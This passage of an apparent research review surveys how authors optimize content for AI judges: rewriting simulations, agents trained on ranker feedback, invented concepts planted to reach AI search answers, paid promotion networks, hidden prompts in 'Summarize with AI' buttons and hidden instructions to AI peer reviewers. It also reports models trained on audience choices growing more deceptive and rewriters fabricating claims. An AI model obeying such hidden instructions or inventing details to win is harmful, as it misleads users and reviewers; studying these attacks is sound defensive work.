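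Except for the tool markets, these tests also lasted a single round. The researchers decided how many authors would optimize, and nobody could respond to the result. Such a test can show that authors have a reason to start optimizing at each adoption rate, but not how quickly they would start or what they would try next. Researchers study those questions with simulations of repeated rewriting.

Martinez calls for trials at several adoption rates, for example with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the documents optimized. The skincare results show why the intermediate rates matter. The famous brand's share of recommendations was 100% when no documents were optimized and 93.8% when all were, but it lost four-fifths of its recommendations when there was a single optimizer. A researcher who compared only the two extremes might conclude that optimization hardly affects the market.

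Such a trial could randomly assign each query an adoption rate and randomly choose which authors rewrite, so that researchers could separate two effects. The direct effect is the difference between adopters and non-adopters at the same adoption rate. The spillover is how much non-adopters gain or lose compared with a market where nobody optimizes. In the simplified ranking example, with half the authors adopting, the direct effect is 0.40 places and the spillover is a loss of 0.20 places. If researchers reported only the direct effect, the method would look valuable at every adoption rate below 100%, even though the authors as a group gain nothing from it.

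Martinez also wants these trials to track what optimization costs, whether visibility becomes concentrated on fewer sources, and how small publishers fare compared with large brands. Information quality matters most at full adoption, when the average change in rank is zero whether the rewriting helped or harmed users. Researchers therefore have to check separately whether the answers are accurate and the recommended products suit the people who asked.

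## Simulations in which authors rewrite round after round

When people compete for the top place in a ranking and can revise their work after each round, the losers copy the winner. *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) reports the earliest controlled competitions of this kind, in which students edited short documents to rank higher for a search query, saw the new ranking and edited again. Nobody told them how the ranking worked, so the winning document was their best clue, and they made their own documents more like it. Raifer and colleagues also showed mathematically that such copying can lead to an equilibrium.

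Authors who imitate the top-ranked document copy its incidental features as well as its strengths. If the top camera listing omits the camera's weight, sellers who imitate it may do the same, and shoppers will have trouble finding that information anywhere. In *Driving the Herd*, Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2021) showed that whoever controls the ranking can exploit this imitation. In competitions among students, they steered what the students wrote by changing which documents ranked first. The researchers were more worried that authors would use the rankings to steer one another than that search engines would do this on purpose.

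*Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations for Multiple Queries* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) found that authors who competed on several queries at once still imitated earlier winners, but somewhat less when they could use generative AI.

### Language models as authors

Researchers had to recruit people again for every new question about such competitions, so Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, built a simulator that replaces the students with language models. A typical run had 30 queries, with four or five agents competing on each for 30 rounds. All the agents in a run used the same small model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 or Google's Gemma 2, and differed only in their assigned persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor. In each round they saw earlier documents and their rankings.

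The researchers compared these results with a student competition from *Search results diversification in competitive search* (Mordo, Reinman and colleagues, 2025), in which groups of four competed for seven rounds. Documents grew more alike in both cases, and the models' documents were more alike than the students'. Llama agents copied outright only slightly more than the students did. By the seventh round, an average of 3.8 out of four student documents were still distinct, compared with 3.75 or 3.6 for the Llama agents, depending on their prompt. Gemma agents copied the most, and their groups of five ended up with only about 2.5 distinct documents.

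*LEMSS* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025), another paper on simulated competitions, reports the same contrast between models and people. The contrast may be due more to the set-up than to language models in general. Agents that share a model would probably write similar documents even if they ignored each other. The agents were also more evenly matched than the students. In the average student game, the best player won about 66% of the rounds, while the best Llama agent won about 35%, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

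The text remained mostly good as documents grew more similar. Three crowd workers judged whether each top-ranked document was valid, stuffed with keywords or spam. On average, the Llama agents' documents received between 2.3 and 2.7 "valid" votes out of three, and the students' received between 2.05 and 2.15. In the 30-round competitions with five agents, quality fell slightly over time.

Mordo and colleagues also tried telling the agents not to copy. The documents became more distinct, but crowd workers graded them lower for quality and relevance in most rounds. The researchers suggest that copying winners may also spread what makes them relevant, so a rule against it could also limit improvement.

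Changing the ranker hardly affected any of these results, whereas changing the agents' language model affected them the most. This may not hold for AI judges, because the three rankers rewarded much the same thing and none of them read and compared documents as a modern AI judge does. One counted matching words, and the other two measured how close a document's numerical representation was to the query's. If the result did hold for AI judges, a provider could do little about imitation by switching the model it uses as a judge.

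### Agents trained to win

Besides copying the last winner, an author with some computing power can train a model on the ranker's feedback. Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLRF*, training small models on pairs of documents to write more like the higher-ranked one. They produced the pairs in two ways. In the static version, a model wrote a document and revised it five times, and the revisions the ranker ranked highest and lowest became a pair. In the dynamic version, five copies of a model competed for 30 rounds on each of 450 queries, and the top and bottom documents of each round became a pair.

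The researchers then entered each trained agent in new competitions against four untrained ones, where it would win 20% of the rounds by chance. The best agent used a Mistral model that had performed worst of the four models before training. After dynamic training, it won 60% of the rounds against agents built on other models and 75% against untrained copies of itself. After static training, it won 29% and 58%. Since static training teaches an agent only what ranks well, the difference suggests that learning how rivals behave also helps considerably. The benefit varied by model. A trained Llama agent won 59% of the rounds against untrained copies of itself, but only 24% against agents built on other models, no more than the best of those untrained rivals.

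Changing the ranker did not remove the advantage. A Mistral agent trained with one ranker won 44% to 58% of the rounds under three others. An agent trained with a different ranker won only 27% to 29% after a switch, which is still more than chance. Some of what an author learns about one judge may therefore still help with another.

The untrained agents improved as they competed, which reduced the trained agent's lead by round 30. When several trained agents competed, their documents became more alike, but overall ranking performance did not change significantly.

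The trained agents won without abandoning their source material. In most rounds, the original document supported more of the sentences in the trained agent's version than in the untrained agent's. But even in the first four rounds, the researchers describe support scores just above 50% as relatively high.

### Twenty rounds with a fixed judge

Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, used a commercial language model as the judge and asked whether the features that win continue to go with quality as authors adapt to them. They took documents from C-SEO Bench, with 20 queries in each of its six domains and five to ten documents per query. Each round went as follows:

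1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the documents for each query five times, in shuffled order, and the researchers average the ranks.
2. A statistical model compares the top 10% of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as length, headings, citations and similarity to the query. It selects the five features that best predict winning, and the winners' average on each one becomes a target.
3. GPT-5.4 mini rewrites some of the losing documents to bring them closer to the targets. A losing document has a 29% chance of a rewrite on average, and winners stay as they are.
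4. At the start and after every fifth round, Claude Haiku 4.5 grades each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The three models come from different companies, which reduces the risk that the grader favors its own style of writing. Gao and colleagues ran the 20 rounds five times. They also checked that higher-ranked documents were more likely to be cited. When Gemini wrote answers from the same documents, a document it cited had an 85% chance of outranking one it didn't cite.

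Their main measure is quality–ranking alignment, the correlation between a document's closeness to the five targets and its quality grade. A value of 1 would mean that documents closer to the targets always had higher grades, and 0 would mean no relationship. The similarity scores in the table also have a maximum of 1, for identical documents.

| | Alignment, start → end | Quality, start → end | Similarity, start → end |
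|---|---|---|---|
| **Retail** | 0.110 → 0.063 | 3.51 → 3.62 | 0.731 → 0.720 |
| **Video games** | 0.129 → 0.062 | 2.27 → 2.23 | 0.334 → 0.348 |
| **Books** | 0.022 → 0.004 | 3.02 → 2.84 | 0.406 → 0.419 |
| **Web** | 0.202 → 0.095 | 2.91 → 2.83 | 0.513 → 0.517 |
| **News** | 0.164 → 0.060 | 2.20 → 2.19 | 0.517 → 0.524 |
| **Debate** | 0.104 → 0.039 | 3.03 → 3.03 | 0.626 → 0.628 |

Alignment fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average. Average quality fell only slightly, from 2.82 to 2.79, though it dropped by 0.18 points in books and rose by 0.11 in retail.

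Alignment can fall without any document getting worse. For example, if careful camera sellers typically write short paragraphs and other sellers then do the same, short paragraphs are no longer a sign of a careful seller.

Average alignment across the six domains fell from 0.122 to 0.068 in the first five rounds, then stayed between 0.054 and 0.072. Alignment in individual domains fluctuated widely. In news, it was higher after 15 rounds than at the start, then fell by two-thirds in the last five rounds. The size of the decline in any one domain therefore depends heavily on when the simulation stops.

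The documents in CHASE barely became more similar, and in retail they became slightly less so, even though the name stands for "Content Homogenization under rAnking Signal Exploitation". This is probably because the rewriter never saw the winning documents. Unlike the agents in CSP, which could read their rivals' work, it received only the document to revise and numerical targets, such as a number of paragraphs, so it had no sentences to copy.

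### How much the decline in alignment means

To test whether rewriting weakens alignment whatever its goal, Gao and colleagues kept the same rewriter but gave it randomly selected features as targets. Alignment then rose by 0.001 in retail and 0.014 in debate, whereas it had fallen by 0.047 and 0.065 in the main experiment. In news it fell by 0.036, compared with 0.104 in the main experiment. Most of the decline therefore seems to have come from targeting the winners' features, though about a third of the decline in news also occurred with random targets.

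This control covers only three of the six domains, with three runs in each. The control runs also began at different levels of alignment from the main runs. In debate, for example, they began at 0.009 instead of 0.104, so they had little alignment to lose.

Human grades give some support to Claude's quality grades. Three annotators graded 60 documents and agreed with one another fairly well, and their grades correlated with Claude's at 0.58. They also found that quality changed less than alignment did. But that is only about ten documents per domain, spread over several rounds, which is too few to confirm the trend in any one domain.

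More basically, alignment does not directly measure how good the judge's rankings are. It concerns five features, which the researchers select again each round, and the judge may also respond to things that none of the 25 features capture. Gemini could therefore keep ranking good documents first while alignment fell. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that missing features may explain part of the decline. A direct test would compare the rankings with the quality grades.

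Alignment was also weak before anyone had adapted. Its highest starting value was 0.202, for web pages, so even there a document's closeness to the winning features was a poor guide to its quality.

The simulations have other limits. The simulated authors receive an unusually clear signal about what wins, and they never plan ahead or try to anticipate their rivals. The judge also never changes, whereas a real provider may retrain its model or change its rules when authors adapt.

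### Five rounds that made documents worse

*Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) reports a bleaker result in only five rounds. The simulated author used AutoGEO, a tool that compares pages an AI search engine cites often with pages it cites less, turns the differences into writing rules, and rewrites pages to follow them. The search platform's defence was to learn the signs of suspicious rewriting by comparing old and new versions of the pages, rank suspicious pages lower among the sources, and warn the answering model about them. The author could see the current defence before rewriting again.

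In a test with shopping queries, the quality of the rewritten documents soon fell below a baseline without manipulation. The answers also became less useful than in the baseline. The defence lost most of its effect as the author adapted.

By the fifth round, one page about the video games *ARK* and *Roblox* advertised "over 100 unique dinosaurs" and elaborate systems for building bases with other players, and it contained four to six claims that the original did not support. The researchers chose this page as an illustration, so the count isn't a typical rate. Their round-by-round grades for the answers also show no steady decline under this defence. Between the first and fifth rounds, clarity went from 0.551 to 0.549 and depth from 0.503 to 0.513.

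Still, the quality of rewritten documents fell in Xu and colleagues' simulation, while average quality in CHASE mostly held. Stricter rules in CHASE may explain the difference. Both teams told their rewriters to preserve facts, but Gao and colleagues also prohibited inventing facts, statistics or quotations, and they discarded any rewrite that changed a document's length by more than half.

Gao and colleagues also had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, audit 3,472 of the rewrites. It found fabrication in 3.4%, missing citations in 2.3% and missing quotations in 2.1%. The share of rewrites with these problems didn't rise over the rounds.

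The audit compared each rewrite with the version before it, so a claim invented in round 3 would count as part of the source in round 4. A document that never won would go through about six rewrites in 20 rounds. If each rewrite independently had a 3.4% chance of adding a fabrication, about 18% of such documents would pick up at least one, although a later rewrite might remove it.

CHASE's losing documents went through about six rewrites, compared with five for the pages that AutoGEO worked on. By that measure, CHASE was only slightly longer than the other simulation, not four times as long. The difference in length therefore probably doesn't explain the different results.

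The kind of target may matter more. A document that should have eight paragraphs can stop changing once it has them, but a rule to give more specific details has no end point, so an author who runs out of true details has a reason to invent some. The dinosaur example fits this pattern. When Xu and colleagues rewarded the author for making checkable facts easier to find, the same page ended up with only one unsupported claim.

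Some of CHASE's targets were also risky. When the winners used many quotations, the prompt included instructions to add quotations from experts but not to make any up. A rewriter whose source contained no quotations could not do both.

The two simulations also measured quality in different groups of documents. The CHASE average covers every document, including winners that nobody rewrote, while Xu and colleagues looked at the rewritten pages. Neither paper tests which of these differences explains the results. Running AutoGEO with CHASE's stricter instructions would be a simple way to test how much the instructions matter.

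### Training on an audience's choices

A model can also learn to mislead without anyone telling it which features to use. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. Each model wrote pairs of messages about the same product, political candidate or news story. A simulated audience of 20 people read both messages, commented on them and chose one. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the message that the majority preferred. In one version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed the model to stay truthful.

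El and Zou summarize the results as follows:

- A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing.
- A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric.
- A 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behavior.

The gains are percentage points above an even split in contests between a trained model and its untrained version, so 6.3% more sales means that the trained model won 56.3% of the choices. The increases in harm are relative, and the starting rates were often low. The sales and election figures also pair a gain from one model or training method with harm from another. The table below uses only the text feedback results. It counts a message as "misleading" if GPT-4o found misrepresentation or disinformation in it.

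| | Share of choices won against the untrained version | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Llama** | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| **Sales, Qwen** | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

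Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, though in four of those the increase was less than two percentage points. In the sixth, Llama became more popular on social media even though it spread less disinformation.

Some of the false details were small. A trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from the 78 in the news report to 80. Readers probably wouldn't notice either error, so they couldn't punish the author for it.

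The simulated audience was a shared AI judge. All 20 members were GPT-4o mini with different personal descriptions, so a phrase that appealed to the underlying model could win many votes at once. El and Zou did not report how strongly the members' errors correlated. If the correlation were 0.7, as it was among the ten copies of a small model described earlier, the 20 members would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

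El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama model and one from its untrained version. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same rate as the simulated audience's 55.9%. This test covered only sales, and it doesn't show whether false claims or better writing caused the preference.

During training, each model's messages competed only with one another. El and Zou later directly compared models trained by the two methods, but neither model could adapt to the other. They warn of a race to the bottom, but they tested what one author learns from an audience, not how rivals would respond. If rivals kept adapting to one another, they might copy the false claims, or the audience might stop believing them.

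### Directions without rates

Imitation is the finding that the simulations support most strongly. Both students and language models copy the winning documents when they can read them, and their documents grow more alike. The decline in alignment is consistent across the six domains in CHASE but depends on one combination of models. The evidence on quality is mixed, since quality slipped slightly in CSP, mostly held in CHASE and fell in the simulation by Xu and colleagues.

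None of these results can be converted into a real-world rate, because a round has no fixed length. Twenty rounds take less than five months if authors revise their pages every week in response to an AI judge, but two decades if they revise once a year. Xu and colleagues cite research from the early 2000s in which about 40% of web pages changed within a week, but pages change for many reasons unrelated to rankings.

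The researchers also choose how many authors take part, and even small design choices can affect the results. In one check on the debate documents, Gao and colleagues gave every losing document the same 30% chance of a rewrite, instead of chances that varied around an average of 29%. Alignment fell from 0.050 to −0.049, so by the end, documents closer to the winning features tended to have slightly lower quality grades. In the main experiment, alignment fell from 0.104 to 0.039, so the decline in the check was about 50% larger.

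The choice of models is another source of uncertainty. In CSP, the model that wrote the documents affected the results more than anything else the researchers varied. Most simulated authors in these studies were small models, far weaker than the best now available. A stronger model might find true details that a weaker one would miss, or invent details that are harder to detect.

The simulations also leave out most of what happens in a market over time. No new authors arrive, none go out of business, and sellers never improve the product itself. In a real market, all of these changes can happen between revisions, so estimating rates requires records of what authors changed, when they changed it and how the judge responded.

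## What has been observed in AI search services

Authors optimized for web search engines long before AI services began to write answers, and outsiders can record which pages those engines return. Product reviews are especially worth recording because many contain affiliate links, which pay the publisher a commission when a reader buys something through them. A poor review can therefore earn money if it ranks high.

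### Product reviews in web search

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) tracked 7,392 searches, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", from August 2022 to September 2023. For most of that time, the study saved the top 20 results about every two weeks from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results.

Affiliate links appeared on 29% of the pages from Google and 42% of those from Bing. When the researchers ran the same searches on a simple research engine with a fixed collection of popular web pages, 18% of the results had affiliate links, compared with 2.35% of the whole collection. Optimization may not fully explain why the rates were higher on Google and Bing, because the research engine also returned fewer reviews. In Google's and Bing's results, pages nearer the top had more affiliate links on average and more repetitive text.

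Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking system during the study. Spam sites often disappeared from the results within two weeks of a change, and pages with affiliate links then slowly returned until the next change. Bevendorff and colleagues considered whether the search engines were losing to spam, winning, or alternating between the two, and judged alternation most likely.

The engines made some progress. Between February and August 2023, the number of affiliate links on Bing's most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70%. But the text in all three engines' results became steadily more repetitive, which the researchers take as a sign that overall quality may not have improved. This is weak evidence, because a repetitive review can still contain good advice.

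Google told Fast Company that the study looked only "narrowly at product review content". The study did cover only product reviews, which the researchers chose because they expected them to be particularly vulnerable.

### Which sites AI services cite

An author who writes for an AI search service first needs the service to retrieve the page. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, asked ten services 120 questions in March 2026 and traced the 17,211 citations in the answers. The share of citations that came from the top 20 websites ranged from 20.5% for DeepSeek to 70.8% for Wenxin, the assistant of the Chinese search company Baidu.

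Some services favor their owners' sites. Sites that Baidu owns received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, nearly 14 times their share of the other services' citations. ByteDance's Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao showed the same tendency.

On average, two services shared only about seven of the 20 sites each cited most. A page that reaches one judge may therefore never reach another, which limits how far authors can reuse a trick across services.

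On average, ordinary users could publish on eight of the ten sites that a service cited most. The researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms, and 15 had low or medium barriers to both. 404 Media reports similar research from Cornell, in which nearly a quarter of all citations came from sites with user-generated content.

### Planting a made-up concept

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether ordinary posts on such sites would reach the answers. They published 27 articles on nine platforms, covering three topics:

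- an invented engineering concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol"
- an invented ergonomic keyboard
- the question of whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years

Each article contained invented details, such as a 94.7% reduction in a fuel-tank problem, which let the researchers recognize their own text in the answers.

Eight of the ten services cited the invented concept within seven days: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity, Grok, Doubao, Kimi, Wenxin and Yuanbao. Qwen and DeepSeek did not. Far fewer services cited the articles on the other topics. Doubao, Qwen and Wenxin cited those about the keyboard, and Perplexity, Qwen and Wenxin cited those about programmers.

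| | Services that cited the articles within a week | Answers that cited them after a service's first citation | Answers that repeated an invented detail after the first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Invented concept** | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| **Invented keyboard** | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| **Opinion on programmers** | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The percentages in the table leave out services that never cited the articles, as well as the days before a service first cited one. Across all services, topics and days, 17.5% of answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated an invented detail.

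The researchers repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including products, places and foods. Nine appeared in at least one service's answers, and the typical topic received citations from five of the ten services.

However, an invented topic, like the invented products in earlier experiments, has little other text to compete with, whereas many pages discuss junior programmers. Liu and colleagues consider this a likely reason for the difference, but their topics also differed in other ways. Because no rival was writing about the invented concept, the test shows how easily new text can enter an answer, but not how well it competes with other optimized text.

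The choice of site mattered more than the number of articles published. In five tests with articles about little-known travel destinations, a single article on a site that AI services often cited always appeared in answers before a matching article on a rarely cited site. The best of the rarely cited sites needed 20 articles to appear in answers. Forty articles on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week.

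The researchers deleted all 27 articles after 11 days, but Doubao kept citing the ones about the invented concept until the experiment ended four days later.

They also paid a GEO firm $14 to promote an invented research topic. The firm published 13 posts within half an hour, and an hour later Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented details. This was a single purchase, so it can't establish how often such services work.

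### Companies that rank themselves first

Companies can also influence AI answers through their own websites, often with "best of" lists that include their own product. The largest count of such lists, the *Self-Promotional Content Data Study* by the marketing firms Minuttia and Convex Works, covers 18,084 questions about software on Google Search and five AI services. Most of the questions were requests for product alternatives or comparisons.

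Of the lists that the platforms cited, 34% to 47% came from companies promoting their own products. Among these, 87% ranked the company's own product first, and only 16% clearly disclosed the connection. A reader of the AI answer is even less likely to notice the connection, because the list appears as one source among several.

Self-promotional lists are widespread, but their share of the cited lists was 12% in one software category and 76% in another. The 20 most cited vendors received only 6% of the citations, so no small group of companies could end the practice by agreeing to stop.

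Scrunch, a company that sells AI search visibility services, reached a similar figure with a different method. *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company analyzed about 10,000 pages that seven AI services had cited in May and June 2026. About a third of the pages it could classify were comparisons or evaluations. In roughly 30% of those, or about one in ten of all classified pages, a company ranked its own product first.

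These figures agree fairly well, but the companies that produced them have a commercial interest in how important such content appears. The closest academic evidence is about a related practice, where companies pay others to publish the lists.

### A paid network in China

For *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) bought two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO firm. The accounts that published them also promoted other clients, so the researchers searched for those clients' names and found more accounts. They counted an account as part of the network if it promoted several clients, shared near-identical titles with another account, or wrote about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

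Researchers identified 3,755 accounts on three Chinese publishing platforms. The 1,985 they analyzed had published an estimated 466,357 promotional articles, mostly for ordinary consumer products and services. On Bilibili, one of the platforms, the median account had nine followers. Accounts with so few followers depend on search engines and AI assistants to find their articles.

Lists grew from 16% of the promotional articles on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. The timing suggests that authors were adapting to the new judges. They did so mainly by opening new accounts. Among 211 accounts active in both years, the median share of lists rose only from 7% to 10%. Simulations with a fixed group of authors do not capture growth through new accounts.

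Large numbers of the articles are also alike. One title template, for a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times across 215 accounts.

To see how much of this material reached AI answers, the researchers asked nine assistants nine questions about products and services the network promoted. Accounts in the network wrote 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. Counting copies on other sites and every page that names the client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine news coverage. Both figures apply to questions the network was trying to influence, so its share of AI citations in general must be much smaller.

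The size of the network is also uncertain. In a sample of 72 accounts, the researchers' rule identified 60 of the 65 that belonged to the network but also accepted five of the seven that did not. However, the search probably missed about a third of the Bilibili accounts it could have reached.

Lists made up 86% of the cited pages in the 20% group and 49% of the other cited pages. This supports the marketing firms' finding that AI services rely heavily on lists, but it does not test their estimate of how many lists come from companies that rank themselves first.

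### Cited but not recommended

An AI assistant can cite a company's self-promotional list without recommending the company. Scrunch compared answers from the same assistant to the same question, with and without a citation to such a list. The assistant recommended the company in about 7% of answers that cited its list and 4% of those that didn't. It mentioned the company in 39% of answers with the citation and 19% of those without. In 63.9% of the answers that cited such a list, the assistant recommended no company.

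Even the small rise in recommendations may not come entirely from the list. A company that is becoming better known might be both cited and recommended more often as a result. To check this, Scrunch took only the answers that did not cite the list and compared those that came before a later citation with the rest. The answers that came before a citation recommended the company more often, even though the later citation could not have affected them. This difference was a quarter to a third as large as the original one. Rijo estimates that this leaves a gain of about two percentage points.

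That check does not rule out every alternative explanation. If an assistant searches for a company by name, it may find both the company's list and independent praise for the company. It would then be more likely to cite the list and recommend the company, even if the list had no influence on the recommendation.

The list may also help the rivals it names. Ray (2026) argues in *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* that Google seems to choose the pages it cites separately from the brands it recommends, so a company that ranks itself first could be helping its competitors get recommended. One possible reason is that praise for a rival is more believable than praise for oneself. If ten camera sellers each published a top ten with their own camera first, a judge could ignore every first place and still get some information from how they ranked the other nine. Sellers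 could respond by naming only weak rivals.

The Chinese data show a similar gap between citations and mentions. In 24 of 27 answers, Yuanbao cited at least one page that named the client in question, but it mentioned the client in only about a quarter of its answers.

Tang, Wang and colleagues also ran a larger test with 14 of the network's clients and eight assistants. The assistants named the client in 52% of answers and the leading brand in its category in 68%. In five categories, at least 79% of answers named the client, but in four others at most 17% did.

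Clients with more articles were no more likely to appear in AI answers, and a separate test with 40 other clients gave the same result. In the invented-topic experiments, however, citations rose from 24 with one article to 128 with 20, although each number of articles was tested on a different topic. Competition could explain the difference, since real products have rivals and existing coverage. But companies that struggle to appear may also buy more articles, which would hide any benefit.

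AI assistants varied in how they treated a campaign for one bicycle brand. Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles about the brand, many of which called it the king in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Gemini repeated this hierarchy, and Wenxin did so in two of three answers. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the first brand's title to commercial promotion.

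Favorable articles also did not hide a company's bad record. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advice company was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned its regulatory penalty. But when they asked which GEO firm was good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one firm that the network promoted.

### Hidden prompts and a fictitious product

Some companies try to influence a user's own assistant instead of optimizing the pages that everyone's assistant reads. Microsoft (2026) found hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. When a user clicks one to get a summary, the assistant also receives instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first in later conversations.

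Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures measure attempts, not how many assistants followed the prompts or how many users received worse advice. A successful attempt affects only the person who clicked, so the company needs many clicks to achieve what one successful web page might.

The best-known Chinese case involved pages that many assistants could read. Wen and colleagues cite an entry in the OECD's AI Incident Monitor about models that allegedly recommended fictitious or low-quality products. Tang, Wang and colleagues describe what is probably the same case. On March 15, 2026, the state broadcaster's annual consumer-rights program showed a paid service that had led major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. Three days later, the newspaper *Securities Times* described GEO firms that distributed articles to a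 dozen platforms and promised clients that assistants would give them as the answer.

The broadcast was a demonstration, much like the planting of the Cactus Gravity Protocol, and it does not establish how many shoppers bought poor products. After it aired, authors changed what they wrote. The share of the network's Bilibili articles with a ranking in the title fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles containing a buyer's question became more common. The number of active accounts did not fall.

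The bicycle campaign kept publishing rankings until September, when 71 of 80 articles suddenly took other forms. Many of these called rankings or AI answers misleading, then explained the brand's "real" standing. The researchers can't tell whether the authors wanted to avoid detection or the clients had asked for something else.

### What would show a decline

These studies show that self-promotion is common in some kinds of AI answers. None of them measured the quality of recommendations before and after optimization spread, so they do not show whether self-promotion has made answers worse.

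Researchers could test whether optimization makes recommendations worse by asking the same questions every month and comparing the recommendations with independent product tests. They would also need a comparison group, because the models, search systems and products all change over the same period. Software categories might provide one. If recommendations got worse in categories where self-promotional lists became more common, but not in similar categories where the share of such lists stayed the same, optimization would be a plausible cause. The comparison would be stronger if recommendation quality had followed the same trend in both groups beforehand.

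A time series alone can be hard to interpret. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found that only 35.7% of the pages Google returned for a query in October 2023 still appeared in March 2024. Yet five Google updates during the study had no large effect on the average quality of the websites in the results. High turnover among pages therefore doesn't show that average quality changed, and a stable average could hide a decline for a particular kind of query.

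The data can also change for reasons unrelated to authors. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that since September 2026 Google has served altered result pages to visitors it suspects of being automated rank trackers. This affected 8% of one tracking company's pages, and another company put the share at 5% to 20%, depending on the tracking service. Social media sites and forums replaced the sites that the companies were tracking. Anyone who used the uncorrected records could mistake the substitution for a real shift in what Google favors.

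## Evidence from peer review and hiring

In peer review and hiring, researchers can compare a language model's judgments with independent ones, which they can rarely do in AI search. People judged papers and job applicants long before language models did, and they left records. Researchers can, for example, compare a model's score for a paper with human reviewers' scores, or check whether a well-written job application still predicts good work.

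### How far AI reviewing has gone

AAAI-26, a meeting of AI researchers, was the first conference to give every paper under full review an official AI review. It received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the system they built for the conference, which reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day for under $1 each. Each of these papers got one clearly labeled AI review and at least two human ones.

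In a survey that drew 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. People chose whether to answer, so their views may not be typical.

The AI reviews included no score or recommendation, and only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said that an AI review had changed their view of a paper. Authors therefore had little to gain from writing for the model that produced them. They have more reason to write for the models that reviewers use privately, because those models may influence the scores.

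Private use is common. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, another large AI conference. An AI-text detector had labeled 21% of them as AI-generated. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that at ICML 2026, a third such conference, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers who were banned from using language models admitted using one.

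ICML also randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to the ban or to a policy that allowed limited AI help. Average scores were almost identical, at 3.31 and 3.32. This doesn't show that AI reviewing is harmless, because some reviewers in both groups used models, and neither policy let a model evaluate the paper.

An author can't know which model a reviewer will use, and that choice can determine whether the paper is recommended for acceptance. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compares six AI reviewers' ratings of the same 150 papers, each with a statement that its authors had used no AI. The strictest model rated 7% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while the two most generous rated 99% that high.

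Researchers also disagree about how good AI reviews are. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) report that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) objects that King and Worthington used ChatGPT as a judge, and that the former editors they consulted had not read the papers as closely as a reviewer would. Li also found no study of how AI reviews affect an ordinary review cycle, in which authors must answer every comment.

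### Hidden instructions

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions for AI reviewers in manuscripts posted online. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for more and counted 18 such manuscripts, with the instructions hidden in white text or tiny print. Ten manuscripts contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The remaining three contained an outline of the whole review, including which strengths to praise and which easily fixed weaknesses to mention.

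Seven of the manuscripts used identical wording, and Lin takes such repetition as a sign that authors picked up the trick from one another. One author planned to withdraw the manuscript. Another defended the text as a trap for reviewers who let a model do their work. Lin finds this hard to believe because all 18 instructions favored the author, while a trap only has to expose the use of a model, for instance by making it review a different paper.

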